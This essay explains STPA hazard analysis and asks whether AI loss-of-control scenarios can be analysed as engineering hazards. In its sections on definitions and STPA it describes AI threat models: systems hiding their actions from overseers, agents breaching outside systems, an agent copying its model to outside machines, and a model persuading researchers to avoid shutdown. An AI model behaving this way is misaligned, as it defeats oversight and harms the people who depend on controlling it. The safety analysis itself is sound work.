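# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis of AI loss-of-control scenarios

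## How STPA works and what loss of control means

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for aircraft, spacecraft, power plants and other systems in which people and software share the work. Since 2022 a few researchers have applied it and related methods from aviation, defence and human factors to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, from conversation to writing software. Some of their analyses cover scenarios in which people lose control of such a system. Critics argue that these scenarios are too poorly defined for engineers to analyse. Judging that dispute requires an understanding of how STPA works and what "loss of control" means, a term that official bodies define slightly differently.

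### Why older methods start from broken parts

Engineers have traditionally analyzed a complicated machine by taking it apart, studying each piece and adding up the results. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace the older hazard analyses to this habit. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides the system into components, asks how each could fail and how often, and combines the answers into a figure for the whole. In fault tree analysis, the analyst links failure events into branching chains that end in an accident, using AND and OR to mark which failures must coincide. For example, moisture might get into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts it, and fragments hit people nearby. The remedies follow from this view of accidents and include thicker metal, a barrier around the tank, and spares for parts that might break.

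The arithmetic holds only if each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system, no feedback loops connect the parts, and failures are statistically random, so that a failure rate is meaningful. Old electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software doesn't, because a program with a design flaw will do the wrong thing every time the conditions that trigger it occur, and no failure rate captures that. The figures can mislead even for hardware. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had estimated that cell venting would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

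The standard teaching case is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. But unfolding the legs shook the sensors enough to produce a momentary touchdown signal in mid-air. This vibration was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The program was also running earlier than planned because its engineers wanted to spread the processor's load. As a result, the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground, although it and the sensors had both worked to specification. The project's safety assessment relied on fault trees and a variant of FMEA. According to Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, the assessment overlooked a missing software requirement that contributed to the crash.

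A system can therefore be safe or reliable without being both. In a diagram from a presentation by INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, FMEA covers cases that are unreliable but not unsafe, fault trees and STPA both cover cases that are unreliable and unsafe, and only STPA covers cases that are unsafe but not unreliable, like the lander.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's alternative is the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of why accidents happen. STPA is the procedure that applies it. In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact, so something has to keep those interactions within bounds. These bounds are called safety constraints, which are conditions the system must satisfy to prevent hazards. Accidents happen when people, machines and institutions fail to enforce the constraints, sometimes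 because a part has broken.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the idea with air traffic. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many planes would try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon, even if each airline's own plan was sensible. Air traffic control has authority over the airlines and keeps the planes apart.

Any such arrangement is a loop in which a controller (a person, team, program or AI) issues commands to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The feedback shapes the controller's process model, which is what it believes about the process. (Engineers use "belief" even for a chip, where it means only stored values.) *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four conditions, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for such a loop to work: the controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of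 it. Accidents occur because one of these conditions does not hold.

### The four steps, with a car that shifts into park

Thomas gives a one-line example of an STPA entry, in which a car's computer commands the transmission to shift into park while the car is moving. The handbook's templates make it easy to fill in the steps before and after that entry.

Step one defines what the analysis is for. The analyst asks the stakeholders which outcomes they find unacceptable, and these are the losses. For cars, Thomas lists loss of life or serious injury (L-1) and damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it (L-2), with customer satisfaction as a possible extra. Then come the hazards. A hazard is a system state that, in worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. One that suits the car is:

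H-1: The vehicle does not keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles [L-1, L-2].

A hazard must describe the whole system, so "transmission fault" does not qualify; it is a possible cause and belongs in step four. A hazard must also be something the designers can influence, which rules out the icy road, and a state that nobody wants, which rules out "the car is moving". The description cannot contain the word "unsafe", because its purpose is to specify what unsafe means. A car that stops suddenly on an empty road harms no one, but it does cause harm if a lorry is close behind. Under the worst-case clause, the analyst assumes the lorry is there.

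To obtain a safety constraint, the analyst inverts the hazard:

SC-1: The vehicle must keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles [H-1].

A second kind of constraint applies when the first one fails. If the vehicle comes too close to something, it must detect this and act to prevent a collision. Rewording a hazard as a constraint is a trivial grammatical change, but it gives engineers a requirement to meet and a reference back to the loss that justifies it. The constraint doesn't specify how to meet it. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a particular device this early, because engineers may then overlook a better solution.

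In step two, the analyst draws the control structure, a model of who directs whom. In the car, the driver is at the top, the shift computer is below, and the transmission and wheels are at the bottom. Commands go down the structure when the driver selects a gear and the computer sends Shift-to-Park. Feedback goes up, so the computer receives the wheel speed and gear position, and the driver sees a gear display. The analyst works out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibility. For example, if the computer may engage park only at a standstill, its process model must include whether the car is moving, so a sensor must report motion. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback for its decisions, or two controllers that can send contradictory commands to the same device.

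An arrow in the diagram shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone will send the command in time or that the recipient will obey it. For example, air traffic control has authority over pilots, but pilots may disregard an instruction when safety requires it.

Step three takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Such a command, in its context, is an unsafe control action (UCA). Leveson and Thomas give four types and call the list provably complete. For the car they might look like this:

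| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Command missing | The computer does not provide Shift-to-Park when the driver switches off the engine and gets out on a slope [H-1] |
| Command given | The computer provides Shift-to-Park while the vehicle is moving [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | The computer provides Shift-to-Park too late, after the driver has released the brake on a slope [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single shift command. If the design needed a continuous signal to hold the lock: the computer stops the signal while the car stands on a slope [H-1] |

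Every entry consists of a controller, a type, a command, a context and a hazard. Beginners tend to leave out the context, but an entry is useless without it, because designers would not include a command that was always dangerous. Shift-to-Park, for example, is harmless at the kerb. The context must also be the true state of affairs, such as "while the vehicle is moving". "When the computer wrongly registers a standstill" is a cause, which belongs in step four. Each entry can then be inverted as the hazard was: the computer must not provide Shift-to-Park while the vehicle is moving.

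The analyst records an unsafe control action even if a safeguard should prevent it. For example, a transmission may have a mechanical lock-out that should block a shift into park at speed, but the analyst still records that shift because the lock-out might fail. STPA is a worst-case analysis throughout and does not estimate likelihood.

### Four classes of loss scenario

Step four identifies loss scenarios, which are causal accounts of why an unsafe control action occurs or why a correct command fails to take effect. This used to be the loosest part of the method. Thomas quotes a complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" compared with step three, and he answers it with four classes of scenario, one for each part of the control loop. In the first, the controller makes a wrong decision although its feedback is correct. In the second, the feedback is bad. In the third, a command goes astray between the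 controller and the process. In the fourth, the command arrives but the process fails to respond.

The third and fourth classes take different forms depending on the type of unsafe control action. If the unsafe action is a missing command, the analyst assumes that the controller does send it and asks what could still stop it from working. If the unsafe action is a command that should not be sent, such as shifting into park at speed, the analyst assumes that the controller does not send it and asks how the car could still end up in park.

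| Class | Park while the car is moving | No park on a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong decision despite correct feedback | The speed signal shows motion, but the program selects park whenever the driver's door opens | The signals show an empty car on a slope, but the program leaves parking to the driver |
| 2. Bad feedback | The wheels lock on ice, the sensors report zero speed, and the computer registers a standstill | The signal that the driver has left never reaches the computer |
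| 3. Command not carried out correctly | The computer sends nothing, but the transmission receives a delayed command from the last stop, or one from an attacker | The computer sends the command, and a wiring fault blocks it |
| 4. Process does not respond correctly | The transmission receives no command and slips into park through wear | The transmission receives the command and jams |

For each cell, the analyst looks for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. The car on ice is an example of the second kind. The wheels have stopped turning, the sensors report this accurately, and the program works as written, so an FMEA would have no broken part to list. The scenario still shows the need for a second measure of motion that does not depend on the wheels.

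Thomas applies the same scheme to the Mars lander. The second class starts from the facts that the lander is in the air and that the touchdown signal does not show this. If no sensor has failed, the footpads must be vibrating. So the analyst asks the specialists a narrow question: what could make the footpads vibrate during descent? Unfolding the legs could, and so could the parachute. The fixes are then fairly plain, such as ignoring the sensors until late in the descent or filtering out very brief signals. Leveson and Thomas caution that an analyst who lists "sensor failure" and "loss of power" without the story that connects them to a command and a hazard has gone back to doing FMEA.

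Thomas reports that every project that used the scheme has found overlooked scenarios. This record should be judged separately from the method's logic. He concedes that the extra rules take longer to teach.

### What "loss of control" means

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer definition depends on the cost of regaining control rather than on whether anyone can see how to do it, so it includes a loss that people eventually reverse at enormous expense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency response, adopts the new wording on the grounds that it limits the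 term to catastrophic and existential risks. That reading seems generous, since regaining control can be extremely costly to a company without being a catastrophe for anyone else.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, without mentioning permanence or cost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives the Code's definition as the risks that arise when people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code also lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intended), deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.

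A newer definition, published in September 2026 by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is close to the European one. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term when people have no dependable way to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The panel was writing about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. People stopped it, so under the Safety Report's definition it was not a loss of control unless stopping it was extremely costly. Under the UN or EU definition, one could argue that control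 was lost for as long as nobody could reliably intervene.

Apollo Research, on its page *All Governances Papers*, responds to this untidiness by proposing three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) find that neither the EU Code nor California's law on frontier AI defines the term fully enough to guide consistent oversight. They respond with a narrower definition for the one setting they study.

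The definitions also don't specify how quickly control is lost. The loss may be sudden, as when a powerful misaligned system breaks out of a developer's laboratory. Barrett and colleagues note that some writers call this decisive loss. Control may also be lost gradually, as society comes to depend on AI and small vulnerabilities accumulate until some event triggers the final loss. Gradual loss is harder to analyze with the older methods. Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside partly because the method assumes an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss may not have.

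Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, the AI system defeats human control, for instance by hiding what it does. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system usually gets things right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control, and adds that people might also release a highly autonomous system on purpose. According to the paper, current evidence shows components of the necessary capabilities but does not show that today's systems could cause a full loss of control.

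Thomas's classes separate active from passive loss of control rather well. An AI that conceals its actions gives its overseers bad feedback, which is the second class. An overseer who receives accurate reports but approves everything unread belongs to the first. The off switch may work perfectly in that passive case, so the EU definition, which is based on whether humans have the ability to direct or shut down a model, fits it less well than the active case.

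The first practical difficulty in an STPA is deciding whether step one should list loss of control as a hazard or a loss. Barrett and colleagues report two views. The more common one treats it as a hazard, a state that may or may not lead to losses such as deaths or economic collapse. The other treats it as a loss in its own right, because losing control harms people whatever happens next. STPA permits either, since stakeholders decide what they find unacceptable, but the choice changes the analysis. An analyst who treats loss of control as a loss can stop after working back to the states that precede it, while one who treats it as a hazard must also specify which losses it can lead to and under what environmental conditions.

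### Two meanings of "control"

Readers who come to STPA from the literature on AI risk can easily misread the word "control". Leveson and Thomas state that it "is interpreted broadly". It covers a pilot's command and a valve's interlock, as well as redundancy, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture. In STAMP, every accident involves inadequate control in this broad sense. The car that shifts into park on the motorway therefore counts as a loss of control, even though it doesn't resemble an AI escaping its developers' control.

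Barrett and colleagues rely on this connection, arguing that control has been lost when a system leaves the bounds set by its safety constraints, so a method for finding such lapses should help with AI. They distinguish their own case studies, which concern a control system with AI as one component, from general loss of control of frontier AI. An AI that nobody can stop would violate many safety constraints, but an AI can violate a constraint while people are still able to stop it. For example, a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file because an approval arrived late has violated a constraint, but its users may restore the file from a backup within minutes.

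## The charge that AI catastrophe cannot be analysed as a hazard

The unanalysability charge is that scenarios in which nobody can stop an AI are too undefined to analyse as engineering hazards. In the deleted-file case, an engineer can diagram the coding assistant, the person who approves its actions and the files it can reach, and then look for why the approval came late. There is no such diagram for an AI that nobody can stop. Several critics argue parts of the charge, but none makes the whole of it. Safety engineers make claims about what their methods require, while other scholars make claims about how people write about AI's future and contradict the engineers on one point.

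### The safety engineers' argument

The fullest engineering critique comes from Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) begins by distinguishing safety from alignment. AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, or getting a system to pursue what people value. To a safety engineer, alignment is a requirement, a statement of what the system should do. Safety concerns the harm a system can do to its surroundings, including harm it does while meeting its requirements perfectly. On this view, the whole hazard analysis remains to be done even after someone has shown that an AI has good goals.

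Khlaaf's central argument is that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Claude came without an operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. Engineers assess a system within its envelope. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm, and aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf concludes that the lack of an envelope has made evaluating the models' risks "intractable", because they have too many possible applications. The argument applies equally to a chatbot's medical advice, but a takeover scenario is especially exposed to it because the AI in such a scenario can usually act in any domain.

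She adds that the usual ways of gaining confidence in software, such as formal verification and exhaustive testing, don't carry over to machine learning. An engineer can tell from a conventional program's design what the program will do, whereas "the design of an ML model determines only how it learns".

Khlaaf supplies the missing envelope by having the analyst pick one application and work through five categories: the domain, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. One of her entries concerns a program that classifies skin cancers. Because its training data under-represent some groups, the program may report a cancer as benign when a clinic uses it on a patient whose skin isn't white. She rates this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. The entry identifies a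 system, a condition, a trigger and a harm.

Later that year, Khlaaf addressed catastrophe explicitly in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), an article for TIME. She wrote that the case for extinction risk depended on a "hypothetical and unproven" danger, namely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability in all domains, would soon arise from language models. She makes the charge most strongly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with her colleague Sarah Myers West. Khlaaf and West put speculative capabilities outside safety frameworks altogether because of their "lack of verifiability". They also object to AI companies' promises that a model will not "autonomously" try to "undermine" safety measures or cause a large-scale "catastrophe", because the companies define none of these words.

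They contrast this with the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. In established practice, engineers argue that the system meets a threshold. The strictest level in their example lets a safety function fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, whereas "no large-scale catastrophe" gives engineers no comparable target. Whether anyone can put probabilities on loss of control is a separate dispute. Khlaaf has made a similar complaint about legislation. In *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, an interview with Weihe, she called the EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" "exceptionally inconsistent and broad", since it combines system safety with social and financial risks that need quite different remedies.

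These objections differ in how much they rule out. Undefined words can be defined, and Khlaaf and West say it would help to assess a specific use or deployment against an agreed threshold. Much of their paper is about whether elected bodies or AI companies should set that threshold, a question that would remain even if every scenario were perfectly specified. They also warn of "a loss of human control" over AI in military targeting, where the programs, officers and chain of decisions are known, so they evidently think that some losses of control can be analysed. They object to analysing the loss of control over an unspecified AI in an unspecified setting.

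The word "speculative" is now harder to defend. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 gives engineers a documented case of some of the capabilities that Khlaaf and West had excluded, though it does not verify an extinction scenario.

### Critics outside safety engineering

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a similar point about scope from a very different direction in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The paper is mainly a history of the pursuit of AGI, which they trace to a family of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, and those ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. According to Jaiswal's summary (2025), they also argue that the race to build AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". If a system is supposed to do everything, "one cannot design appropriate tests" for it, so they urge researchers to build well-scoped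 systems instead.

The history doesn't affect whether an engineer can analyse a scenario, because people with objectionable motives can still describe a system precisely. The argument about scope does, but it also makes catastrophic risk harder to dismiss, because nobody can rule out the worst outcomes of a system they can't test. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers shouldn't build such systems, not that the systems are harmless.

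*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, partly supports the critics because it finds no agreed definition of the term. But it also warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, may assume the views they criticise are more uniform than they are. A vague definition in one scenario is not evidence that the definitions in other scenarios are vague.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, offers some of the best support for the charge, though its writer takes AGI seriously. The writer once worked at an engineering firm where everyone knew exactly what a subsystem had to do: deliver a certain measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below set limits. The post then imagines an AI that can found and run innovative companies by itself for years. It says "Nobody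 knows!" what such an AI should be doing at any given moment, and that this is precisely what would make it valuable. It adds that developers could test this AI safely only in surroundings very unlike the ones it would work in, so they would need to understand it well enough to extrapolate from one to the other.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society, make a broader attack. They searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk and read the 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. They argue that the scenarios are neither verifiable nor falsifiable, and so numerous that no argument can reduce them to "a manageable number of assessable scenarios". They also object that almost none of the papers mention the chips, money, infrastructure and institutions on which AI depends. Instead, AI appears as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing.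 One of the few exceptions, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, discusses the physical limits on shrinking transistors.

Only the second criticism is a finding from the 81 papers. The first appears in the methods section, as the reviewers' reason for judging plausibility rather than truth. The search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI" but no hazard-analysis method, and the search ended in September 2024. The reviewers also excluded writing that wasn't peer reviewed, which they acknowledge dominates this debate. Their study is therefore weak evidence about whether an engineer could analyse an AI catastrophe, though it is good evidence of how academics imagine one.

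It also contradicts Khlaaf. She finds too little engineering in the AI debate, while Bareis and colleagues find too much, because they object to authors treating complicated social futures as events to formalise and calculate. A good STPA would probably satisfy her more than them, but it could partly address their complaint about missing institutions, because a control structure can include regulators, managers and suppliers as well as machines.

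### Three conditions for an analysable scenario

Politics and history aside, the charge is that catastrophe scenarios fail three conditions. A scenario that fails them could still be true and important. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts the increasingly popular view of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering with a simpler view, on which the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Research on such a scenario could count as AI safety on the second view even if it doesn't on the first. But nobody should present a scenario as an engineering hazard if it fails the conditions.

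1. There is a bounded system with identifiable controllers.
2. There is a stated causal path from a state of that system to a loss.
3. There is some way to check the result against evidence.

The first condition comes from Khlaaf's envelope and from Gebru and Torres's complaint about scope. It requires an analyst to state what lies inside and outside the system, and who can send which commands to whom. This is less demanding than the old engineering firm's standard, because STPA starts from what must not happen. A company that doesn't know what its AI manager should be doing at a given time can still require that the AI never move money without a named officer's approval, and can draw the officer, the AI and the link to the bank. "Humanity" does not qualify as a controller, because nobody can say what commands it sends or what feedback it gets.

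A scenario that uses undefined words or omits material conditions does not give a full causal path. "The AI becomes superintelligent and takes over" gives a beginning and an end. A causal path would also include the access the AI had, the command that somebody sent or failed to send, the process that changed as a result, and how people were harmed. One fair test is whether a reader can point to the step at which a particular safeguard would have interrupted the path.

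Evidence is the hardest of the three conditions to meet, and an analysis can satisfy the other two without it. The condition can't require the catastrophe to have already happened, because every safety analysis of a new reactor design would then fail it. People can check the individual links, such as whether a monitor detects a certain kind of output, whether the approver reads what arrives, and whether a shutdown command takes effect in time. Incidents and experiments can both provide these checks, although the forum post's point about testing applies here, and a link that holds in a test may fail in use.

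### What STPA can answer in principle

STPA's method answers part of the charge, whatever system is being analysed. There are no failure rates for an AI that escapes control, but STPA doesn't need failure rates or past accidents. The analyst works from the control structure, so the analysis can begin with a diagram of a system that nobody has built yet. Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that starting early lets the results shape the design.

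Khlaaf accepts much of this. She rejects FMEA for AI on the same grounds as Leveson, and her 2023 paper recommends STPA, listing it among the techniques that are "additionally necessary" for analysing emergent behaviour. Mylius cites her as one of its proponents for AI. Her recommendation is consistent with her criticism of people who use the language of safety engineering without a defined system, because she recommends the method to people who have one. However, her endorsement is brief. She builds her own framework on a US military standard that ranks hazards by severity and frequency, and she never proposes an STPA of AI takeover.

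Mylius also describes some practical evidence for STPA from a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of a service. If the defects they found had been caught at the start, at least four major incidents would probably have been prevented. But the engineers were studying an existing service, so they could list its parts and ask colleagues about it.

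An analyst applying STPA to "AI takeover" can complete step one without knowing anything more about the scenario. The loss is mass death, the hazard is that an AI system operates outside human control, and the constraint, by inversion, is that AI systems must stay under human control. Step two is to model the control structure, which requires knowing which AI it is, who runs it, on whose computers and with what permissions, and who can tell it to stop. Without these details, the analyst has no commands to examine in step three and no control loops in which to look for causes in step four.

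An analyst can follow the procedure without noticing the problem. She can fill the boxes with "humanity", "oversight" and "the AI", and write "humanity does not provide oversight when the AI is dangerous". This sentence has the controller, missing command and context that the handbook requires, but an engineer could not use it to decide what to build.

Suppose instead that a company runs a coding agent on its own servers. The agent can open network connections, a monitoring program raises alerts, and an engineer on duty can revoke the agent's credentials. The analyst can then write that the engineer does not revoke the credentials while the agent is copying the company's model to an outside machine. The designers can ask whether the alert would arrive in time and whether the engineer would believe it. This scenario meets the first condition and partly meets the second, but it is much smaller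 than the scenarios the critics attacked. If the agent has already copied itself to machines that nobody can identify, the engineer no longer controls it, and the analyst needs a new diagram with someone else at the top.

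## First proposals and analyses of code and image generators

The first hazard analyses of general-purpose AI covered systems much less dangerous than an agent that copies itself to outside machines. Between 2021 and 2024, analysts studied a program that suggests code, text-to-image generators, and two pieces of medical software. During the same years, other researchers argued that AI developers should borrow more widely from safety engineering, and some of them were concerned about catastrophes.

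### Proposals to borrow from safety engineering

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, a control engineer who studies technology policy at Delft University of Technology, drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He objected that "AI safety" research dealt mostly with the model's objective, data and parameters. One of his examples is predictive policing. A developer can correct a measured bias in the model's predictions, but officers who already over-police some neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. The developer will miss this unless they include the police in the system they analyse.

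Dobbe also applied the four conditions for a working control loop to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly using a risk-classification program. Many families had to sell their homes or cars. The program relied on illegitimate inputs, it had no model of how false accusations affect families, and no safety goal ruled such accusations out. Dobbe argues that if the designers had modelled the effects on a family's money and health, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and a proper way to contest them.

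He recommended STPA mainly for software, since Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. He also wanted analysts to include the companies that supply the software, such as cloud platforms. He called large language models "unsafe by design" because their complexity and flexibility make it hard for developers to impose reasonable safety requirements. He was concerned with damage to the environment and to cultural heritage, and with errors that hurt particular groups. His case studies were all past events, and none involved an AI that people could not stop. He didn't carry out an STPA himself, and he warned that the flexibility of AI would make process models and control structures hard to write. He returned to system safety three years later with *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety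 Report.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) addressed catastrophe, which they loosely defined as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They collected more than 100 techniques from an international standard on risk assessment and from practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped those that suit only business risks, neglect rare but extreme events, or concentrate on routine human tasks or hardware reliability, and sorted the remaining ten into three grades.

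| Technique | What a company does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects expert forecasts in rounds and shares the reasoning anonymously in between | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Ranks risks by consequence and by likelihood or vulnerability | Strongly recommended |
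| Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Works back from a risk to its causes by repeatedly asking why | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws how causes and consequences influence one another | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Draws a risk's causes and consequences, with the controls on both sides | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event would change the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
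| STPA | Works back from an undesired event to the ways controls may not have their effect | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Answers a standard list of questions | Encouraged |

Koessler and Schuett added STPA, which wasn't in the standard, because catastrophic risks from AI involve complicated interactions between technical, economic and political factors, but they gave it their lowest grade. Two of the three techniques they graded highest normally use likelihood estimates, which STPA leaves out.

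In one of their suggestions for the fishbone method, Koessler and Schuett say a company about to test a model could ask how the model might avoid being shut down. Could it persuade a researcher to leave it running? Is there a moment, such as a change of shift, when nobody is checking what it does? An STPA analyst would recognise these as questions about a controller, a missing command and poor feedback, and they concern loss of control directly. But Koessler and Schuett offer them as an example of what a company might do and don't work through the answers.

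They also state that the ten techniques will not be sufficient for catastrophic risks, and that companies must also test their models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. The shutdown example suggests why testing is needed, since a diagram can show that a safeguard depends on one researcher's judgement, but finding out how persuasive the model is takes an experiment. Mylius later said that STPA can indicate which capabilities a company needs to set limits on, and that test results in turn inform the process models.

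### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

By then OpenAI had tried hazard analysis on one of its own models. Codex was a language model further trained on public code, which programmers could use through an API or through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model and included some findings from a hazard analysis. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues published the framework in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), a year before Khlaaf argued that general-purpose models lack an operational envelope. Their method resembles a preliminary system hazard analysis, in which the analyst lists and rates sources of hazard. Unlike STPA, it doesn't involve drawing a control structure or looking for unsafe control actions.

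They tested Codex's abilities before rating any hazards, because an ordinary risk assessment assumes that the analyst roughly knows what the system can do, and nobody yet knew this about Codex. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It did best on requests that a single function or module could satisfy, and it could not handle the high-level requirements for an aircraft.

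The framework has six sources of hazard: applications of the model, alignment, system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. It has four losses, namely direct harm, incitement or radicalisation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement that damage people's lives. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf and colleagues had too little data for numerical probabilities, so they judged the likelihoods with the help of the capability tests. The two ratings together determine what managers should do. Their sample entries for the Codex API come out as follows:

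| Hazard | Rating before controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Codex continues buggy code with more bugs | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex suggests code that encodes bias against some groups | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex helps malicious groups build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |

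The framework's misalignment entry concerns buggy code. Khlaaf and colleagues defined alignment as the degree to which an AI's behaviour accords with its user's intentions. In their example, a programmer using Copilot to improve some software enters code containing a bug, perhaps a subtle and accidental one. Copilot adds further defects, and the finished software endangers its users' security and privacy. The proposed controls are tools that inspect the code for flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and better documentation. A related entry covers suggestions that look correct but don't do what the user wanted, which could hold back novice programmers. Both entries treat misalignment as a fault in a suggestion that the programmer can reject, and the framework has no entry for a model that works against its overseers.

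The weapons entry shows how much the ratings depended on when they were made. Help with weapons was rated more acceptable than buggy code because Codex couldn't yet provide much help. The controls, which limited how often people could use the model and how many helper functions it could generate, lowered the severity from catastrophic to major, but the required decision stayed the same. The likelihood, which one would expect such limits to reduce instead, was already at the bottom of the scale. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this risk to grow as the model advanced, and they asked for continuous evaluation, without which a rating of this kind goes out of date with the next model.

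The top of the severity scale is also too coarse for the scenarios that worry Koessler and Schuett. Category 1 covers any accident that causes death, so an accident that kills one person gets the same severity as one that kills millions.

The section on system design comes closest to discussing loss of control. Khlaaf and colleagues worried that developers would come to trust the model so much that they stopped noticing safety problems they would have caught by hand, which is a small-scale form of passive loss of control. They called this "falling asleep at the wheel" and suggested highlighting the generated code and adding delays between suggestions to encourage people to read them.

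### STPA and FMEA of image generators

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA to text-to-image tools, along with FMEA for comparison. Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University and her co-authors, most of them at Google Research, held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such tools. They then analysed three stages separately: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures, and using the finished tool. For the last stage, they imagined a filmmaker preparing storyboards for a client. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

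The losses, which came from the workshops and interviews, were losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. One hazard in the data stage was a training dataset that contains harmful content. In the control structure, a "responsible ML" team sets requirements for a product team, which designs the automatic filters. One unsafe control action is that the responsible ML team provides its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. In another, the model gets the wrong constraints. At the next stage, the researchers found a possible cause for this: the product team adjusts the model but never sees the results from the image filter, because the responsible ML team designed it. In Thomas's scheme, this would be a case of bad feedback.

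Rismani and colleagues listed 47 unsafe control actions over the three stages and, by coincidence, 47 failure modes. They had not expected some of these problems. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups. New vocabulary often comes from marginalised communities, so the tool might not recognise words that artists from those communities use. Both methods found this problem, but only STPA found the late requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that problems like the late requirements rarely appear in the literature because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

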